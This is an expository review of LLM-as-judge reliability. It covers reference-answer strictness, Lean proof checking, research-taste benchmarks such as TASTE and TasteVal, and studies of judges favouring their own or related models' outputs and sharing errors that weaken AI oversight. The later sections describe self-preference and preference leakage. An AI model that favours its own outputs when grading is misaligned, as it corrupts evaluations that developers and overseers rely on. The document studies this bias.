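A judge that has a reference answer can be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, the judge compared answers with official ones and agreed with people on 88.3% of them. It caught 97% of the wrong answers but accepted only 85% of the right ones. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

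LLM judges have a similar problem with student proofs. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants with a model that had the instructor's solution. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of a student's solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On one part of the problem, the assistants agreed on 93% of the submissions but the model agreed with either group on only 33%. The model's grading required steps that the course allowed students to skip, and it sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

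A fixed reference is especially a problem when many answers are acceptable. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges relying only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete list. For proofs, clear instructions may reduce the problem. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, told its human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, regardless of method.

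New research mathematics has no reference solution, and few people may be qualified to grade it. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians graded models' answers to 18 research-level questions from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40. Some graders failed a proof because they didn't know that a result it cited existed, so a second expert could not always tell whether a proof was right.

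### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can settle whether an argument is valid without a grader. In Lean, a widely used system, mathematicians or AI models write both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program then checks that every step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if there is any gap. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains why mathematicians value this. Nobody can personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on familiar authors and trusted journals. With a formal proof, they can rely on a result wherever it was published.

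AI-written mathematics makes this more useful, because models can produce proofs much faster than experts can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It later withdrew three, none of which had been formalised, because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, explains what people still need to check.

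The main task is to make sure that the theorem in the code matches the theorem in the paper. The post gives a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But the code allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although no one could prove it. A statement that is accidentally easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the check.

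The code may also prove only part of what the paper claims. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could assume it did.

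Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long, and the post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. It compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Comparing the formal statement with the paper is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, and much less work than checking a long proof. But it can be difficult when the statement depends on concepts that Lean's standard library doesn't yet define. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, warns that people still need to verify that its formal statements match the originals.

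The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof compiles, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting or worth proving, which remains a matter of expert opinion.

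## Research proposals: predicting what researchers prefer

No test comparable to a proof checker can show whether a research project is worth doing before it starts, so researchers rely on judgment, often called research taste. Experienced researchers frequently disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. All the proposals concern AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Most models did no better than guessing. On a benchmark published two months later, which scores research decisions by their results, the best model did better than human experts.

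### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, such as why defences that score well on a benchmark fail against new attacks. It then wrote about 80 new proposals per question. Several rounds of mostly automated selection left three proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total.

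Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals. Four people read each group of three proposals, gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. The two pairs did not talk to each other, so discussion would not bring their scores closer together if it only made people give in to their partners.

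| Agreement with the other pair | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues describe agreement as rising from 53% to 68%, but this compares all judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from 76 and 65 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence for filtering by confidence after discussion is stronger, because agreement was then much higher among confident judgments than among the rest. Discussion may have helped mainly by showing researchers when they had good reason to be confident.

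Recordings of the discussions suggest why talking didn't help more. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of relevant earlier work, all of which a conversation can fix. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently.

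Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68% to 83% but left only 18 pairs, so they added pairs of proposals written for different questions. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40. The final set has 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

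### Why the expert baseline is 77% or 83%

When two proposals answer different questions, there may be no other researcher who scored both, so Baig and colleagues simulated one. For each proposal, they randomly drew a score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then checked whether the label favoured the proposal with the higher score. They left out ties and found 77% agreement over the 85 pairs they could check.

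Mixing scores from different people can create disagreement where there is none. Suppose the label favours proposal A, and two other researchers give these scores:

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 4 | 3 |
| Second researcher | 2 | 1 |

Both researchers prefer A, so both agree with the label. But the second scores more strictly, so if the draw pairs that researcher's 2 for A with the first researcher's 3 for B, the simulated preference is for B. This happens in one of the four possible combinations, so the method would estimate agreement at 75%.

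The more usual method compares the label only with researchers who scored both proposals. An accompanying post by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) reports 83% agreement by this method, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Those 50 may be easier or harder than the rest. With so few pairs, the two estimates are statistically compatible.

Neither figure is the highest score a model could reach. Each label records one person's preference, which others might not share. If each researcher independently had an 87% chance of choosing the generally preferred proposal, two researchers would agree 77% of the time, and a model that always predicted the general preference would score about 87%.

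### Nineteen models

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at their highest reasoning settings. Each model saw two proposals and estimated how likely each was to be preferred. The team averaged the results over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the question the proposals were meant to answer.

The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points for each. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model more than two standard errors above chance. But if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so this result alone is weak evidence that Fable 5 has any skill at the task. Its improvement from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest is more encouraging. It gained a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, though on the same 92 pairs. The evidence that models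 trail the researchers is stronger, since most score about 25 points below the researchers' 77%.

Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences did not reliably improve accuracy, which ranged from 35% to 66% across five models and four versions of the prompt. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, which is a poor guide to whether a proposal is good.

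Baig and colleagues found two main causes of the poor results. The first is position bias. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models whose estimates shifted more tended to be less accurate, even when their estimates were averaged over both orders.

The second is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on this. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, how well they answered it was the main basis for 42% of the models' explanations, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

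Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, or about 51 correct answers. Its overall score of 60% means about 55 correct answers, which leaves only about four for the 18 same-question pairs. Random guessing would score that low less than 2% of the time. If both percentages come from the same setup, Fable 5 judged these pairs by a standard that often favored the proposal researchers liked less. Baig and colleagues cite the 69% on the different-question pairs as a reason to think that future models could close the gap with researchers.

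### Objections to the comparison

The sample is small. The 92 pairs overlap heavily because they reuse 50 proposals, and the ten researchers came from only two organisations, so other AI safety researchers might have different preferences.

The labels also come from selected judgments. Across all the proposals, researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, so the 77% applies only to cases in which one of them was confident and saw a large difference. The selection ignored whether the other pair agreed, so it isn't circular. But TASTE therefore doesn't show how well researchers would do on an ordinary set of proposals, where they might not beat the models.

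The researchers had 90 minutes to grade 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or only about ten minutes per proposal. The models had no web search and used only roughly 500 to 5,000 tokens per comparison. Unlike the models, which worked alone, the researchers could correct misunderstandings with a colleague, so it is fairest to say that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals.

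The models may have been at a further disadvantage because Claude Opus 4.6 had already graded the candidate proposals and discarded most of them. If other models share its preferences, they would consider most of the remaining proposals good and have little basis for choosing between them. Including some of the discarded proposals would show whether models can at least recognise the weaker ones.

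### InsightPro: scores instead of choices

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a model judge. InsightPro itself is a database of condensed findings from AI papers that helps models come up with research ideas. To check the judges they used to evaluate it, the researchers had three experts score 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra had generated all the ideas using six different systems. Averaged over the six qualities, the correlation was 0.57 among the experts' scores and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra's scores and the experts'.

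Whether this puts the model level with an expert depends on how the 0.59 was calculated. If it is the average correlation with individual experts, the comparison is fair. If it is the correlation with the three experts' average score, the Spearman-Brown formula suggests that another expert would reach about 0.67, somewhat ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Either way, its judgments clearly reflected much of what the experts valued. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43.

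The gap between the two studies has a lot to do with the proposals. For scores that roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that two raters put a random pair of items in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.57 therefore corresponds to about 69% agreement on pairs, and the 53% agreement among TASTE's researchers before discussion corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09. The InsightPro experts agreed far more without any filtering, which suggests that the ideas they judged differed in more obvious ways. Those ideas came from six systems and covered 12 research areas, whereas TASTE's came from one system that had already removed its weaker attempts.

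The ideas differed in how much detail they contained, because Liu and colleagues left each in its system's usual format. In a separate experiment, they had the same ideas written up as short cards and as longer research plans. For one version of their system, the average soundness score from two model judges rose from 3.79 out of 5 for the cards to 4.08 for the plans, while contribution scores changed by at most 0.14. A longer plan can make a more complete argument, so a higher soundness score isn't necessarily a mistake. But if people and models both reward detail, some of their agreement comes from the write-up rather than the idea. Even so, the experts agreed least on soundness, and it was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra fell short of them.

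### SoundnessBench: accepting flawed designs

Correlations like InsightPro's can't show whether a model is too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether models would reject flawed study designs. It took papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and extracted each study's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. Of the 1,099 proposals, 641 came from papers that reviewers had rated sound and 458 from papers they had rated unsound. It excluded papers with middling ratings.

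Twelve models classified every proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with one that told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong.

| Average of 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound proposals accepted | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 59% | 58% |

The last row is calculated from the published rates. A program that guessed or gave every proposal the same verdict would score 50%. The strict prompt made the models reject more proposals from both groups, but it didn't make them better at telling the groups apart. The effect varied widely between models. On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every proposal.

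The labels are a weak point because they come from conference reviewers who had read the whole paper. A design can look reasonable until the results reveal a problem, and a model that saw only the plan would be marked wrong for missing it. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so there is no measure of how often experts agree with each other, and another researcher might also have accepted many of the proposals judged unsound.

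TASTE, like JudgeBench, can't detect leniency. TASTE and InsightPro provide the kind of evidence a research group needs if it uses a model to rank ideas, but a group that uses a model to decide whether to spend money on a single idea needs to know the model's error rates on sound and unsound proposals.

### TasteVal: scoring decisions by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's final solution on unseen data rather than relying on expert opinion. The benchmark has eight machine-learning problems, on topics such as choosing training data or predicting human preferences. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

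Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same work with the same coding agent and budget. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two final scores differ, the researchers use the lower one for the comparison.

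Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison was demanding because it set the model's typical run against the best human attempt, and the experts had been paid to read about the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

The problems are easier to make progress on than much real research, because a quick and reliable score shows whether each change helped. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data from two models. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four problems the drop is not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this harder version.

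The transcripts also show that good results don't require good judgment at every step. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and was worse at deciding whether a result was real.

### When disagreeing with experts is a mistake

In TasteVal, a model can choose experiments that every expert would have advised against and still win. When someone can measure an experiment's outcome, an expert's preference is a prediction, and disagreeing with it is a mistake only if the expert was right. Agreement with experts is then useful mainly as an easier substitute for running the experiment.

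This applies to only some of the disagreements in TASTE. Some were about how well a technique would work, which an experiment could in principle have settled, so a model that contradicted the label might have been correct. Others came from weighing importance against tractability differently, which no experiment could have settled. A score of 60% doesn't show how many of the other 40% were errors, correct predictions or different priorities. Still, the models are unlikely to have scored low because they judged better than the experts. If a model changes its preference when the proposals swap places, at least one of its two answers is wrong by any standard.

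Standards based on later events also have problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well models anticipate which problems and methods a research community will pursue after a cutoff date. The paper warns that this does not measure scientific merit, because the community may have overlooked a good direction. As a check, blinded experts compared AI proposals that matched no later work with human papers that were also unmatched, and considered the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. Comparing ideas with later papers can also still require a judge. Liu and colleagues tested whether the multi-agent version of their system could anticipate 69 later papers. The system's ideas included the key mechanism of 21% of the papers according to GPT-6 Astra, but 11% according to Claude Opus 5.5.

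The four benchmarks therefore differ in what they ask of a model as well as in how they score it.

| | Task | Standard | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Choose between two proposals | One confident researcher's preference | 92 pairs |
| InsightPro | Score an idea on six qualities | Three experts' scores | 72 ideas |
| SoundnessBench | Accept or reject a study design | Ratings by reviewers of the full paper | 1,099 proposals |
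| TasteVal | Choose experiments and learn from them | Final score on unseen data | 8 problems |

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE but slightly ahead of the expert baseline on the four TasteVal problems above. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks test different skills. TasteVal provides the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that their benchmark doesn't measure the choice of problems. It also lets a model recover from a bad idea by trying another. In TASTE, a model must judge from a single reading whether a problem matters and whether the plan would work, with no results to learn from.

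One of their side experiments comes closer to what TASTE's researchers did. They had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. Models have so far closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Models therefore seem partly able to judge whether a planned experiment will work, at least when they have earlier results to go on.

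Choosing a research question may be harder for models than designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Carrying out TASTE's 50 proposals and scoring the results would show whether the researchers' preferences predict success, but it would be expensive. Each of the human-written proposals they were modeled on was meant to take one or two researchers four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that size, all 50 would take roughly 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. The results still would not show which of two successful projects was more worth doing.

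## Models judging their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. In the InsightPro study, GPT-6 Astra scored research ideas that it had also generated. Because it had generated every idea, self-preference could have raised all the scores without favouring any one idea. Most comparisons of models lack that safeguard, because the judge is often one of the models being compared or closely related to one.

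### Separating bias from a deserved win

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should choose its own most of the time, so counting how often it does so doesn't reveal a bias. Researchers need an outside standard, and some use questions with known answers while others use independent raters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a neutral judge's preference for an answer from the preference of the model that wrote it.

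Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time.

| | Judge's own answer is right | Judge's own answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Judge picks the rival's answer | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge gives its own answers 88% of the wins, but the correct share is 80%. Out of every 100 wins, it wrongly gives 12 to its own answers and four to competing answers, for a net excess of eight percentage points.

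Even the 12 unearned wins may not be self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong will probably struggle to judge anyone's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge in the example picked the substitute nine times out of 20, only three of its 12 unearned wins would depend on who wrote the answer. An equally accurate third model would get 85% of the wins, provided the judge treated right answers the same way, so the judge's advantage from authorship would be three points.

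### Early evidence from news summaries

The best-known early study is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time.

The researchers had no quality ratings, so they checked whether the judges' preferences were compatible. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 30% of the time. For each pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%.

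To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. The researchers also swapped the labels showing who had written each summary. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as theirs. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

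Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the comparison of summaries, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own summary about half the time when it was the worse one, but they chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This result depends on GPT-5's judgments and on at most 173 summaries per test, but it suggests that much of the original effect came from judges that couldn't identify the better summary.

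### Warranted and unwarranted preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics questions that only one of the two models had got right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. When its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because its own answers were seldom wrong. Larger models generally chose their own wrong answers more often than smaller ones did.

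Roytburg and colleagues reran this experiment and three others with their control. On average, 89.6% of the measured preference for wrong or inferior answers disappeared, because the judges backed other models' bad answers nearly as often as their own. The table shows a pattern that this average obscures. It lists how often models from the Qwen2.5 family backed their own bad answer, and how many percentage points more often they did so than they backed another model's.

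| Qwen2.5 model | General knowledge: own answer backed | Excess over another model's | Open-ended requests: own answer backed | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | not tested | not tested |

The excess grows steadily with model size, even on open-ended requests, where larger models chose their own inferior answers less often. For the 72B model, 31% to 40% of the measured preference remained after the control on each of the three tests with known answers. The figure of one tenth therefore understates the real preference in larger models, which are the ones people use as judges. The samples for these models are small, with only 50 general-knowledge questions for the 72B version, and the family dates from 2024.

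Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The judge's agreement with its own conclusion therefore doesn't fully explain the excess either.

### Does a more capable judge favour itself less?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored all the answers. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

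| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The results support the paper's conclusion that greater capability doesn't make a judge fairer. The correlation between models' bias towards their own answers and their ability to spot a clearly better answer, calculated from the published results, is only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The study therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that more capable models are more biased.

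Subtracting the baseline cannot remove a judge's general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline covers pairs of other models' answers, with either one as the designated answer, so it should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a consistent verdict. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them would still show a positive bias. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that it writes in a style that most judges, including Claude, favor less. Checking how the other 19 judges voted on the same pairs would help separate a judge's bias toward or against its own answers from a general preference for a style.

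The quality scores are also rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin used to define equal quality. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better than guessing even on pairs with a large difference in quality. This result is hard to believe for such capable models, and may be due to the required one-letter reply.

### Judges and the models they helped train

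Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later acts as a judge, it may favour its "student". Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B. The three models then judged the students against one another. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B as the student.

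The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same pair of students. For example, if GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, each student averages 50% across the two judges. Each judge gives its own student 60%, which is 20% above that average, so the leakage score is 20%.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
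|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

These figures come from the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score falls as the relation becomes more distant, although the judges from older series were also weaker and may have been less sensitive to style. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero for both kinds of student. That could mean that neither judge favours its student, or that both prefer similar styles and would favour either student over a third company's. The score is based on disagreement between the two judges, so it would not detect a preference they share.

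When asked to identify their own student's answers, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse, but a small text classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. The students had evidently picked up features of their teachers' writing. These features could affect a verdict even though the judge could not identify the source, so hiding the author's name would not remove this bias.

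### Mistakes that the judge shares

Style isn't the only thing related models have in common. If a judge would have given the same wrong answer itself, it is likely to accept that answer as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a similarity score that works like Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For two models that are each right on half of a set of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.25 for right answers plus 0.08 for matching wrong ones, or 0.33. If they actually give the same answer 60% of the time, the similarity is 0.40. (The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.)

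Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the weaker model higher. After adjusting for accuracy, a model's similarity to the judge still correlated with the scores the judge gave it, at 0.35 to 0.65. The correlation was weaker for larger Qwen and Llama judges but didn't disappear. Goel and colleagues note that proving similarity causes higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

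The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

### How many opinions does a panel provide?

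Using judges from several companies might help, since one judge's mistakes could cancel out another's. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven companies. In the main tasks, the models judged how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct.

The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

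effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On the first task, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's majority verdict | Best single judge |
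|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer, RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing one judge per company didn't help, since the seven judges were still equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Even unanimous verdicts on MNLI were wrong 9.1% of the time.

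But comparing the models with nine independent votes is too harsh. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. If only 55 of 100 people prefer a label, several judges may reasonably choose the other one, which counts as a shared error. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing random labels from the 100 available. By the same formula, nine simulated people would provide only about 4 to 5.5 independent votes, which is still roughly twice as many as the models provide. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the low figure on RewardBench, whose labels are mostly based on correctness and safety.

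The best single judge is also a hard standard, because identifying it requires labelled examples. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues, who proposed such panels in 2024, compared them with the average judge. A panel is therefore a sensible choice for someone without labels, but it won't catch most of the mistakes its members share.

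*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that, for rubric grading, the median verdict of several judges was not clearly better than the best single judge's on any of seven datasets. In 82 of 83 cases where one judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

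### Removing names, style and relatives

It is easy to hide the name of the model that wrote an answer, and the swapped-label test suggests that names can matter. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias a judge in either direction. Style is harder to hide. Li and colleagues had a small model rewrite answers to remove their style while keeping the content. Leakage between GPT and Gemini then fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but leakage between Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

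A more realistic test used comparisons that people had already judged, each including an answer from a model related to GPT-4. It measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model's answer than wrongly rejected it.

| Remedy | Difference in error rates (zero is unbiased) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
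| Calibration with a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing didn't help here, so the earlier reduction may depend on the models or the way of rewriting. The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning substantially reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found inconsistent effects and some increases, particularly for Qwen models. In Kohli's study, reasoning made the judges' errors more alike, raising φ from 0.391 to 0.456.

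Asking judges narrower questions looks more promising. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four models, but LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Rubrics don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overestimated its own HealthBench score by nearly 11 points. Gemma judges also tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

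The most direct remedy is to exclude models from the same family as judges. In the leakage experiment, switching from the same model to another in its series cut the score by more than half. Judges that read images can also favor their own family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of the 12 ratings that Qwen-based models gave one another were higher than expected. But exclusion can't remove a preference or an error that models from different companies share.

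### When the judges' makers lead the ranking

When the leading models have close scores, even a small grader bias can determine their order. On HealthBench Professional, a three-point bias toward OpenAI's models in GPT-5.4's grading would account for GPT-6 Astra's entire lead over Claude Fable 5, while a bias against them would mean the true lead is larger. No published study has measured GPT-5.4's bias on this test.

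If LLM judges favor their own company's models, a panel with judges from several companies can balance out the bias among those companies, but it still puts other companies at a disadvantage. Suppose each of GDPval-AA's three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, raises its own company's chance of winning by six percentage points. In a comparison between two of these companies, the effects cancel out on average. Against a company with no judge on the panel, each of the three gains six points in the third of comparisons that its own model judges, or two points overall.

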